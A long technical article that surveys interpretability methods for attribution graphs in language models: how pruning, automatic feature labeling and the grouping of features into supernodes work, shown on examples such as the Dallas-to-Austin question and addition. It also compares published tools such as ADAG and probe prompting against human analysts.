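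A standard graph shows only active features, even when the inactivity of other features explains the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst needs to know that the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

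Even when the graph includes the relevant features, the threshold can remove them. In the five-node example, a step with 10% of the influence disappears at 0.7. The risk is greater when a model's transcoder splits one concept among many features, because the program ranks each feature separately, before anyone has grouped them. Twenty features with 0.5% of the influence each would together have as much influence as that 10% step, but the program could prune them all.

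Patel and colleagues may have encountered this problem. They pruned graphs for 100 two-step questions, such as the Dallas one, at a threshold of 0.4. One of the pruned graphs contained no feature for the intermediate step, so no method of labeling or grouping could have found it. They do not say whether pruning removed the feature or whether it was missing from the start. Pruning the same graph again at a higher threshold would help show which.

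## Labeling features

After pruning, each feature in the graph still needs a label. Programs can now label every feature, and in one small test their labels scored about as well as an expert's. But an accurate label can leave out what matters for the prompt, and the usual scores do not reflect this omission.

### What analysts and programs look at

According to Ameisen and colleagues, the easiest features to label are input features, which respond to particular tokens, and output features, which promote particular tokens. Input features are common in the early layers and output features in the late ones. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, so an analyst may need all the evidence used in the Dallas analysis: sample texts, promoted and suppressed tokens, neighbours in the graph and the prompt.

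A good label for a feature can depend on the prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature in the graph was more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Someone reading only its sample texts might have labeled it "synergy". The analysts put it in their Michael Jordan group because its response to the name was what mattered for this prompt.

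The labeling program that Patel and colleagues built uses less information. For each feature, it gives GPT-5 mini five sample texts with the most active tokens marked, the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt. It instructs the model to rely mainly on the texts and to use the prompt only to settle ambiguities. The model does not receive the feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its neighbours in the graph. The model returns a name of up to five words and a line of detail.

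One feature in the graph for the Dallas prompt had the label "capital (economics)". It was active on the word "capital" in texts about loans and markets, and Patel and colleagues agreed with the label after checking those texts. But the prompt is about a capital city, so the label does not explain what the feature was doing in this graph. An analyst could look at which features it fed, and might find that it only helped the model register the word "capital".

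The instructions also cover choices that analysts would otherwise make case by case. For example, the program may use "say X" only if X consistently appears right after the active token. It therefore gave the label "say capital city" to a feature that was active on words like "in" and "from" before the names of capital cities. The program must also use a specific name instead of a broad category if the name recurs in the sample texts, even in a minority of them.

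### Explainer and simulator

Nobody can check thousands of labels by hand, so researchers test whether a label predicts what the feature does. The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). One language model, the explainer, reads sample texts with the activity marked and writes a label. Another, the simulator, receives the label and the texts without the activity, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activity *p* and the actual activity *a*:

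r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) ÷ √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

where p̄ and ā are the averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activity, and about 0 if they are no help.

Take a made-up feature and three possible labels for it:

| Token | Actual activity | Predicted from "Texas and its cities" | Predicted from "place names" | Predicted from "the word Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
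| Dallas | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Texas | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Austin | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Denver | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.95** | **0.58** | **0.63** |

The label "place names" loses points for being too broad, and "the word Texas" loses points for being too narrow. The best label scores less than 1 because it does not predict that the feature is more active on "Texas" than on "Austin".

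In early work, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had a label that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's labels were also worse than the ones people wrote. Part of the problem was probably that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label describes them well. Scores rose when the researchers used more capable models to write the labels, or asked GPT-4 to come up with counterexamples and revise its label.

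Even a high score shows only that the label predicts activity on texts like those in the test. OpenAI notes that the label describes a correlation and could fail badly on other kinds of text.

### Distant causes and effects

Sample texts show where a feature is active, and lists of promoted tokens show its direct effect at that position. Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence suffers from "locality bias", because the feature's cause may lie much earlier in the text and its effect much later.

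OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. Both kinds of neuron would have the same sample texts, so an explainer could easily give them the same label.

Arora and colleagues measured how common distant causes are in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They picked 128 neurons at random from each layer and, for each neuron, found the 20 passages of web text on which it was most active. They calculated how much of that activity came from each earlier token. The eight preceding tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers, and explained less and less of it in later layers.

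To study distant effects, researchers looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct next token. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time. This happened less often in later layers, where neurons have fewer remaining layers through which to affect other positions.

These figures are for neurons and may not hold for transcoder features. The researchers also left out the special token that marks the beginning of a text, which received most of the attribution in later layers. The results are still a good reason to distrust labels for middle-layer features that are based on a few words around the active token. An explainer can read the rest of the passage and guess at a distant cause, but the marked tokens do not show whether the guess is right.

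### Attribution profiles

To correct for this, Arora and colleagues replace sample texts and promoted tokens with attribution profiles. A profile has two parts, which the program calculates for each neuron on each prompt:

input attribution from token i = x(i) · ∂a/∂x(i)

output contribution to token j = a × ∂y(j)/∂a

Here *a* is the neuron's activity, x(i) is the list of numbers that represents token *i* at the model's input, and y(j) is the model's score for *j* as the next token, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The gradients are computed with attention patterns and other nonlinear parts held fixed, much as in an attribution graph.

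Suppose a "say Austin" neuron has an activity of 4 at the end of the Dallas prompt. Its input attribution might be 2.4 from "Dallas", 1.2 from "capital" and 0.4 from the other tokens. If the gradient for "Austin" is 0.5, the neuron adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that token's score. If the gradient for "Houston" is −0.1, the neuron subtracts 0.4 from the score for "Houston". The usual sample texts would mark only the tokens where the neuron is active, without showing that "Dallas" and "capital" activated it.

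ADAG uses the profiles to form groups. To label a group, it first averages the profiles of the group's members, then runs an explainer and a simulator twice, once for inputs and once for outputs. For inputs, both are 8-billion-parameter Llama models that other researchers had fine-tuned for these tasks. The explainer receives the prompts with the most important tokens marked, and the simulator predicts a value for every token. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 does both tasks. It receives each prompt's possible next tokens with scores from −10 to 10 and writes a label. In a separate call, it receives the label and predicts the scores.

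For each kind of label, the program writes several candidates and keeps the best-scoring one. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the input and output labels into one to three words, such as "Dallas Texas". If a group suppresses its outputs, the label takes the form "not[southern capitals]".

Profiles describe only what a group does on the chosen prompts, so a label based on questions about state capitals may not hold for other prompts. They also don't show which other groups the influence passed through between the prompt's tokens and the outputs, so an analyst would still need the graph to see that.

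### An expert and a language model compared

Arora and colleagues used these scores to compare a person's labels with a program's. In earlier work, they had picked out eight groups of neurons by hand for the Dallas question. An expert and the explainer models received the same evidence about each group and described what activates it and what it promotes. The simulators then scored both sets of labels.

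| Group | Input label: expert | Input label: model | Output label: expert | Output label: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| say a location | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.656 | 0.846 |
| say a capital | 0.853 | 0.797 | 0.518 | 0.727 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| capital | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.792 | 0.828 |
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
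| location | 0.618 | 0.771 | 0.579 | 0.739 |
| **Mean** | **0.779** | **0.774** | **0.648** | **0.812** |

The expert and the model scored almost equally on input labels on average, but the expert did better on "Texas" and on all three "say" groups, with the largest lead on "say Austin". The model did better on the other four groups, which mostly correspond to words in the question. The expert probably led on "say Austin" because it depends on both a city in Texas and a request for a capital, and an expert who knows how the circuit works can recognise that combination from partial evidence. Neither did especially well on this group, though.

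The model's output labels beat the expert's for every group except "say Austin", where they tied. The model's lead was largest for "Dallas" and "state". These groups act mostly through other groups, so a person may not easily see which outputs they promote.

The comparison favored the model in one respect, because the program made 20 attempts at each label and kept the one with the highest score, while Arora and colleagues mention no such selection for the expert. They report that going from 5 attempts to 20 improved input labels substantially. The expert still scored 0.005 higher on inputs, so a single attempt by the model would probably have lost. But a program can easily make 20 attempts, so the best of 20 is a fair measure of what a user would get.

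The comparison is a less fair measure of how good the labels are, because the program chose them using the same score that decided the comparison. Some labels may have won only because they suited the simulator. In ADAG's full run on questions about state capitals, the best-scoring input label for one group begins with the meaningless word "mustacheardownloader". A person would find that label less useful than its score suggests.

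Some output labels from that run also include numbers the simulator has to predict. One gives −8 for "Indianapolis" and −10 for "Indiana". Because the simulator predicts scores for the same prompts the explainer used, such a label contains some of the answers. If the model's labels for the eight groups also included such numbers, part of its lead on outputs came from copying them, which an expert would have been less likely to do.

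The comparison also used only one expert, and all eight groups came from one well-understood question. Another expert might have scored much higher or lower. Still, the result makes it reasonable to let a program write first drafts of such labels, especially for outputs. It does not show that a program can interpret a graph as well as an analyst, because the expert had only the same evidence as the program, while analysts normally also look at a group's neighbours.

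Condensing the labels can cause further problems. Group 59 of the full run appears as "not[southern capitals]" in one of the paper's tables and as "not[major capitals]" in another. In a separate study of a prompt that gets Llama to give harmful medical advice, the program labeled one group "urgent medication reminders", but after intervening on the group, Arora and colleagues concluded that it seemed to handle instruction-following in general.

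### Scores for single features

Patel and colleagues scored labels for single features with two multiple-choice tests. In the first, a language model receives the evidence about a feature and ten labels, and has to pick the right label. It did so 79.9% of the time, against 10% by chance. In the second, it receives one label and ten texts, and has to pick the five texts that activate the feature. It found 85.4% of them on average, against 50% by chance.

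These are good scores for a method that takes little effort, but they are hard to compare with a person's work because nobody labeled the same features by hand. The tests are also harder when the wrong answers resemble the right one. If nine of the labels are about sport and one is about cities, "city names" is enough to identify a feature for Dallas. If the graph contains several Dallas features, as graphs from single-layer transcoders often do, even an excellent label might not distinguish one from another. The 79.9% therefore depends on both the quality of the labels and the similarity of the features.

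### What the labels missed in arithmetic

The coarse labels that Patel and colleagues got for arithmetic are a more serious problem. On about 200 addition prompts, their system gave names to 1,885 groups of features, and a language model sorted the names by type:

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as particular digits or plus signs | 1,228 | 65% |
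| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The feature names for "114+405=" and "60+90=" included "digit tokens", "year digits" and "digits and currency". From these names, a reader could tell that the prompt contained numbers and that the model was about to output one.

Analysts at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the graph handled the last digit. On this path, a feature that was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9 led to features for sums ending in 5. Another path estimated the size of the answer, with features for sums around 92. Together, the two paths gave 95.

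The analysts could tell these features apart by their plots of all 10,000 sums, with the first number along one side of a square and the second along the other. The feature for 6 and 9 appears as a regular grid of points because it depends only on the last digits. A feature for sums around 92 appears as a diagonal band because many pairs of numbers add up to about 92.

Five passages of ordinary text might include a date, a price and a row from a table, and from these an explainer could reasonably label both features "digits". That label would be true of both but would leave out the difference that explains the answer.

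The problem barely showed in the test scores. On 20 of the arithmetic graphs, the labels of single features scored 73% and 81% on the two multiple-choice tests, only a few points below the system's usual results. Group labels scored 87% on a similar test of whether a model could tell which feature belonged to a group. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about how the model works. The group label "Digits" passes because features that respond to digits are easy to tell apart from other features.

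Some of the missing structure may not have been in the graphs. Patel and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, which writes one digit at a time, so their graph for 114 + 405 covers only the first digit of the answer, the 5 in 519. A path for the last digit would matter little there. But the model still has to estimate the size of the answer to choose the first digit, and no label in that graph refers to size.

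A program can find this kind of structure if it has better evidence. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on all 10,000 sums in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which took about six hours of tracing on four graphics processors. For 18 + 24, its labels included "sums near 42", "correct even sums" and "first operand 37-42". These are much closer to what the analysts found in Claude, although others, such as "correct diverse addition", are still vague. The improvement came at least partly from the prompts. People chose them knowing that a complete set of sums would show what each group responds to, and few other behaviours have such a convenient complete set.

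Even then, a label can leave out something that a plot shows clearly. Arora and colleagues' plot for "sums near 42" shows that the group is active for sums around 40 and around 140. An analyst who saw the plot might suspect that the group ignores the hundreds digit, but someone who read only the label would have no reason to consider this.

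## Grouping features into supernodes

Three published programs can sort the features of a graph into supernodes without an analyst reading them one at a time. In automatic tests, their groups score about as well as groups made by people, or better. But these tests mostly measure how similar the features in a group are, or how much of the graph the groups cover. A program can score well on both measures and still miss the distinction that explains the output.

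### What people decide when they group

A model often spreads one concept over many features, none of which has much effect alone. Suppose ten "Texas" features each contribute 0.3 to a "say Austin" feature. None of those edges would stand out among tens of thousands, but a supernode grouping all ten would contribute 3. An analyst can also suppress the whole supernode in an experiment, whereas suppressing only one of the ten features might change almost nothing.

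Whoever groups the features has to decide which ones are relevant, how broad each group should be, and whether a feature represents X or promotes it. Patel and colleagues wrote several pages of instructions for GPT-5 mini that cover all three decisions.

A feature is relevant if it helps explain how the traced model got from the prompt to the output. The language model that groups the features is instructed to leave out most features for punctuation, articles and prepositions. According to its instructions, leaving a feature ungrouped "is not a failure". It is also instructed to keep features for plausible wrong answers, such as neighbouring states, because these may show which other answers were represented in the traced model's computation.

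The right breadth for a group depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Patel and colleagues' prompts include two questions, one in French and one in Spanish, about which season follows spring. A "seasons" group would be enough to show that the model recognised the topic, but an analyst needs a separate group for summer to explain why the model answered "summer" instead of "winter". Under the instructions, analysts therefore keep two groups separate if the difference helps to explain why the model produced one output instead of another.

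Putting X features and "say X" features in the same supernode can make an experiment hard to interpret. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" features help the model reach "Austin", while "say Texas" features promote a wrong answer. Suppressing a group that contained both would remove both a step towards "Austin" and a competitor to it, and the two effects might partly cancel out. The instructions exclude features that suppress X from both groups for the same reason.

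### ADAG

ADAG, Arora and colleagues' system, groups components before it labels them. It takes a set of related prompts, such as questions about the capitals of different states. It traces a graph for each prompt and calculates the input and output attribution profiles of every neuron in the graph.

The program then compares every pair of neurons on each prompt where both appear. It calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles, *p*, and of their output profiles, *q*. Cosine similarity is 1 if two profiles have the same proportions, 0 if they have nothing in common and −1 if they are exact opposites. The program changes negative values to 0 and combines the two numbers with a harmonic mean:

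similarity = 2pq ÷ (p + q)

A harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. Here are three made-up pairs of neurons, all of which respond to "Dallas":

| Effect on the outputs | p | q | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both promote "Austin" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One promotes "Austin", the other promotes many cities | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| One promotes "Austin", the other weakly suppresses it | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |

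With the ordinary mean, the last pair would still count as somewhat similar, and the program might put both neurons in one group. The harmonic mean prevents this for that prompt.

After averaging the similarities over all the prompts that two neurons share, the program applies spectral clustering. This treats the neurons as a network in which similar neurons have strong links, and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity, the program computes

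L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and finds the *k* eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron *k* coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the points into *k* groups. Dividing by the totals in D is called normalising, and it stops the program from putting most neurons in one huge group and splitting off a few stragglers.

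Arora and colleagues tested several versions on the state-capital questions. They measured how much the groups varied in size (the standard deviation divided by the mean), how often two neurons in a group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, and the silhouette score. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if neurons are much more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group. With 64 groups, the results included these:

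| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette score | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (chosen) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means applied directly to the profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

(Both rows for the ordinary mean use the version that sets negative values to 0.)

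The chosen method does best at keeping groups similar in size and avoiding opposite pairs, but it doesn't have the best silhouette score, so the choice depended on which properties the researchers valued most. Avoiding opposite pairs is clearly useful for experiments. The case for groups of similar size is weaker, because a circuit might have forty features for one concept and two for another. Even the best silhouette score, 0.27, is low, which suggests that many neurons fit a neighbouring group nearly as well as their own.

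Arora and colleagues set the number of groups at 64 for the state capitals and 20 for prompts asking for medical advice. Someone studying a new behaviour would probably have to try several numbers and judge which groups made the most sense.

ADAG puts every neuron in a group and cannot leave one out as irrelevant. On the Dallas question, 25 of the 64 groups appear in the graph, including "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo", which hardly affect the answer. The researchers handled relevance at the end, when they chose what to display. Their main diagram shows only the 50 strongest links between groups and the groups they connect.

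The 25 groups also include one labeled "Dallas Texas", but none for Texas alone. In an earlier study, the researchers made the groups by hand and kept "Dallas" and "Texas" separate. The separation matters because the graph is mainly supposed to show the step from Dallas to Texas. Arora and colleagues say that ADAG's results match those of the earlier study, and the "Dallas Texas" group does strongly affect the answer. But if that group contains both Dallas and Texas neurons, the step happens inside the group and the diagram doesn't show it.

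The profiles may be the cause. A "Dallas" neuron and a "Texas" neuron can both get most of their input from the token "Dallas" and end up promoting "Austin". Their profiles would look alike, because profiles don't include a neuron's position along the path from input to output. Using more groups might separate the two neurons, but the user would need a reason to try that.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules instead of clustering. Their program first keeps the features that account for 95% of the influence in a graph. A language model then picks out the main concepts in the prompt and its answer and writes test sentences about them. The test sentences for the Dallas prompt included "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas".

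The program measures each feature's activity on every token of the test sentences and summarises it in a few numbers, which the researchers call an activation signature. The signature records, for instance, whether the feature always peaks on the same token, and whether it peaks on function words (such as "is", "the" and "of") or content words (such as "Texas").

One feature in layer 20 shows why the test sentences help. On the Dallas prompt it was active only on the final "is", so it might have been a feature for that word. In the test sentences it was also active on "as" and "the", and it was by far most active on a "the" just before "capital city". The program therefore named it "Say (capital)". The feature was also fairly active on the "is" before "Austin", so it may promote the names of capitals as well as the word "capital".

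The program assigns roles by going through the following rules in order and stopping at the first one that fits:

| Order | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single word | Peaks on the same token in at least 80% of test sentences, and on no other |
| 2 | "Say X" | Is at least twice as active on function words as on content words, peaks on function words with a confidence of at least 0.90, and is in layer 7 or later |
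| 3 | Relationship | Has activity spread widely over the sentence (median sparsity below 0.45) |
| 4 | Concept | Is in layer 3 or earlier, or peaks on content words at least half the time, or is less than twice as active on function words as on content words |
| 5 | Review | Fits none of the above; the program leaves it out |

Sparsity here is the feature's peak activity minus its mean activity, divided by the peak. A feature active on one token out of ten has a sparsity of 0.9, while one equally active on every token has a sparsity of 0.

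The program names a feature for a single word or a concept after the content word on which it is most active. For a "say X" feature, the program searches up to seven tokens away from the function word for the associated content word. It searches forwards from "is" and "the", and backwards from "of". The program then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode, leaving out any feature whose role or name was stable in less than 60% of the test sentences.

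Birardi and Paulo used pilot graphs to settle on the roles and the thresholds. They also chose the order of the rules and a list of 87 English function words. The exact thresholds don't seem to matter much. In an appendix, they report that moving any one of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, although they list this sensitivity as unmeasured among the paper's limitations.

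The number of roles is harder to defend. The researchers ran standard clustering methods on the signatures of about 8,000 features and found between 8 and 13 natural types, not four. The four roles follow the boundaries between these types fairly well but combine several of them.

The word list also limits the program to one language. On the French prompt "le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is"), the program produced incoherent results until the researchers added French function words.

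A more basic limit is that every name has to come from a word in the prompt or the test sentences. The test sentences for the Dallas prompt mention Texas because the language model that generated them had learned that Dallas is in Texas. If Gemma had reached "Austin" through an unexpected concept, no test sentence would mention that concept, and its features would be grouped under another name or left ungrouped.

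Names can also be too specific. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with the one for Oakland and found 148 features in both. The program put 119 of them in the same group both times. Among the other 29, fifteen moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)" and four from "Texas" to "California". The researchers consider these changes appropriate because each feature follows the new answer. But a feature that promotes Austin in one graph and Sacramento in the other probably promotes capitals in general, and an analyst who saw both graphs would be more likely to put it in "say a capital". The program cannot distinguish a feature for Austin from one for capitals in general using the Dallas sentences alone, because Austin is the only capital in them.

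Across all pairs of state prompts, 77% of shared features stayed in the same group, 16% changed groups appropriately and 7% moved to an unrelated group. For prompts about book characters, 40% moved to an unrelated group. The researchers think this is largely because literary names are hard to match by keyword.

### Grouping by a language model

The program that Patel and colleagues wrote is the simplest of the three. It gives GPT-5 mini the labels of the features, the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens, and asks for groups. It works in three stages:

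1. **Propose.** GPT-5 mini reads the labels of the 50 most influential features, creates groups, and leaves irrelevant features out.
2. **Assign.** It reads the remaining labels in batches of 50 and adds each feature to an existing group or leaves it out. It can create a new group, but only rarely.
3. **Refine.** It reviews all the groups together, and can rename them, merge them, drop them or move features that are clearly in the wrong place.

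On 15 graphs for which the final stage could use every feature, it reduced the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3 and the number of grouped features from 250 to 208.

Under the instructions for this stage, GPT-5 mini should also put features for unrelated senses of a word, like the one labeled "capital (economics)" on the Dallas prompt, in one group. That group might be called "capital (general)" and should be separate from the group for capital cities. This prevents a misleading group, but it relies on the label correctly describing what the feature does in this graph.

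Like the labeling step, this step doesn't give GPT-5 mini the edges, the layers or the features' positions in the prompt, so it cannot check the labels against the graph. Patel and colleagues call the method "naive" for this reason. An analyst often works backwards from the output and groups features partly by what they feed into. The program groups them by their labels, so a labeling mistake usually causes a grouping mistake.

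The remaining human choices are nearly all in the instructions, some of which suit certain prompts better than others. In the first stage, GPT-5 mini is told not to create groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances". This rule suits a question about Dallas, where a group for prepositions would be clutter. But for "The keys on the cabinet", which Gemma completes with "are", an analyst would want to know how the model matched the verb to the plural "keys" rather than the singular "cabinet". The shared part of the instructions makes an exception for prompts about grammar, which conflicts with the first-stage rule.

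### Human and automatic groups on 15 graphs

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with groups people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B. For each group, a language model described every member and then wrote one description of the whole group. A language-model judge used the group description in two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the group. In text detection, it had to pick which five of ten texts activate members of the group.

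| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Program, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Program, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Program, top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Program, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
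| Guessing | | | 10% | 50% |

The fairest comparison uses the program's top 50 features, because those groups are closest in size to the human ones. There, the program scores 14 percentage points higher on feature detection and ties on text detection.

Feature detection may favour the program because GPT-5 mini grouped features with similar descriptions, and the test checks for that same similarity. The people who made the other groups could also look at the sample texts and the graph. Birardi and Paulo point out that analysts sometimes put a feature with several meanings in a group because one of those meanings matters for the prompt. If the feature's description mentioned only its other meanings, a judge looking for a member of the group would pass over it, and the human group would score lower even though the analyst's decision was good.

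Text detection depends less on descriptions than feature detection does. The judge still works from a group description, but it has to recognise real texts. The program has no lead on this test, which suggests that much of its lead on feature detection came from the shared descriptions.

The wrong answers in the tests may also have affected the scores, because they came from features that the grouping had left out. If a person groups the five most important "Texas" features and ignores three minor ones, any of those three could appear as a wrong answer, and the judge would have no good way to reject it. This probably explains why the program's score on feature detection rose from 82% to 93% when it used all the features instead of the top 200. It had then grouped most of the features that resembled each other, so the ones left over were easy to tell apart from the grouped ones. The groups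 themselves may not have been any better, and the score on text detection hardly changed.

Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges, using the version of the program that grouped all features. The program kept a large lead over the human groups on feature detection, scoring 93% to 66% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85% to 58% with Claude Haiku 4.5. On text detection, the human groups were ahead by about one point with both judges. The results therefore do not depend on GPT-5 mini judging its own output, but changing the judge does not remove any effect of the shared descriptions.

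Neither test checks whether the program grouped features as people did, or whether its groups explain the output. The program's arithmetic groups scored 87% on feature detection but revealed almost nothing about how Gemma adds. Comparing the groups directly is more informative, and Patel and colleagues show eight pairs of graphs side by side. For one of the prompts about seasons, the program made a "say summer" group where people had made a general one for seasons and times of year. For "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", it separated countries, nationalities and languages, which people had combined into broader groups. When Gemma had to name Michael Jordan's sport in French, the program also found a "say football" group that competed with basketball.

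In these examples, the program's groups seem at least as useful as the human ones. But all eight prompts are about facts or word meanings. Four of the 15 graphs depend on grammar, including the one about the keys, and two involve simple sums. The published pairs include none of these six, even though the instructions and labels seem most likely to cause trouble there.

### Two groupings of the Dallas graph

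Birardi and Paulo compared their groups with a person's on a single graph, for the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia hosts a version of this graph that someone grouped by hand.

| | Person | Probe prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 21 | 458 |
| Groups | 5 | 8 |
| Average features per group | 4 | 57 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The program's eight groups were "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". It left out 724 of the 1,182 features it started with.

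The two scores work as they do for pruning, except that ungrouped features count as unexplained. A replacement score of 0.53 means that 53% of the influence on the output travels from the prompt through grouped features alone. The person's groups scored 0.30.

The program covered more of the graph but used 22 times as many features. The person's 21 features reached a completeness of 0.70, so they must have included many of the most important ones. The next 437 features added only 0.13 to completeness. They added 0.23 to the replacement score, which is more sensitive to gaps because one missing feature can break a whole path.

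These scores also depend only on which features are in any group, not on how well the features are sorted among groups. Both scores would have been the same if the program had put all 458 features in one group or assigned them at random to eight. In the experiments where the researchers swapped one state's groups for another's, the two groupings did about equally well, which is better evidence that the program's groups are meaningful.

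An analyst might still reasonably prefer the smaller version, because one person can check 21 features in an afternoon and be fairly sure that each one belongs. With 458 features, the analyst would have to trust the rules or check a sample. The Dallas graph may also be tidier than most, since Birardi and Paulo say that their method typically produces 30 to 50 named groups per graph.

### Finding the intermediate step

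Questions like the Dallas one allow a better test, because the researchers know which group the program should find. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 such questions, 50 with a U.S. state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. Their program found a group for the right state or country in 97 of them.

A program first searched the group names for the state or country, and the researchers then corrected its mistakes by hand. They removed false matches, such as a group that matched only because its name included "University". They also added matches the program had missed because the group's name used "Portuguese" instead of "Portugal".

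They also examined the three failures by hand. In two, the pruned graph contained a feature for the intermediate step, but GPT-5 mini had not put it in a group. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature. Excluding that graph, the grouping step succeeded in 97 of 99 cases.

This is strong evidence that the program can find a familiar kind of step in a small graph. The graphs had about 45 features on average, of which the program grouped 27. Suppressing these groups usually made the right answer less likely, so the groups affected the answer as well as having plausible names.

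The result may not carry over to steps that nobody expects. GPT-5 mini could easily infer from the mention of Dallas in the prompt that a "Texas" group belongs in the graph. The instructions require group names to come from the features' labels and not from the prompt, but a language model may not always comply. Several of the instructions also suit questions about capitals unusually well. They include protecting intermediate reasoning steps, keeping neighbouring states and countries, and dissolving any group named "containment verb". The last of these would be an odd instruction to include unless many prompts contained the word "containing".

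The count also covers only one group per graph. It does not show how many of the other groups were wrong or useless, or whether every feature in the "Texas" group belonged there. Without human groupings of the same 100 graphs, there is no way to know whether an analyst would have found the two features the program missed.

Patel and colleagues repeated the same questions with graphs of Gemma's neurons instead of transcoder features. The program grouped only 22% of the neurons, compared with 60% of the features, probably because many neurons have no clear meaning to label. To group about as many neurons as features, the researchers had to start with about 150 neurons per graph. Even then, the neuron graph for Burlington had no "Vermont" group, although the feature graph had one. The researchers do not report how many of the 100 steps the program found among neurons.

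### Money and machine time

Grouping features with a language model is cheap. Patel and colleagues paid about $0.05 for each graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for each graph of about 585 features, including the labels. Both prices work out to around a tenth of a cent per feature. All 100 capital-city graphs would have cost about $5. These prices cover only the calls to GPT-5 mini, not the computing needed to make the graphs.

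Probe prompting takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre processor. This includes generating the graph, measuring the features on the test sentences and forming the groups. Birardi and Paulo do not give a price.

For ADAG, Arora and colleagues report only the tracing time. Four Nvidia H100 processors took six hours to trace the 10,000 sums, or roughly nine seconds of processor time per sum. This figure cannot be compared directly with the time for probe prompting, because the H100 is much faster than the L4 and the figure excludes clustering and labeling.

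An analyst is unlikely to choose a method based on any of these costs. Grouping even a large graph costs $0.60, far less than an hour of a researcher's time, so an analyst could run the program several times with different instructions to see which groups persist. The researcher's time spent checking the groups would soon cost more than the runs.

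## Choosing prompts and working out the mechanism

Besides labels and groups, explaining an output requires an analyst to choose a prompt suited to the question, decide which paths through the graph matter, and propose a mechanism. In the best-known example, analysts at Anthropic expected a model to improvise a rhyme and found that it had prepared for one. Later researchers looked for the same mechanism in many other models, with mixed results, partly because they defined planning differently.

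### Choosing a prompt

A prompt is useful if the possible mechanisms would lead to different outputs or graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines whether Qwen-3 models prepare for words they have not yet written. One prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. If nothing in the model represented "accountant" at that point, there would be little reason to expect "an" over "a".

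Prompts that call for "a" are much less informative than those that call for "an", because "a" is more common and a model can produce it by default, as the two smallest models always did. Of the five models whose graphs Hanna and Ameisen studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Its graphs contained "accountant" features that were active on the word "is" and helped promote "an". Suppressing such features made "an" less likely where it was correct but had almost no effect on prompts that called for "a", so someone who tested only those prompts would have missed the mechanism.

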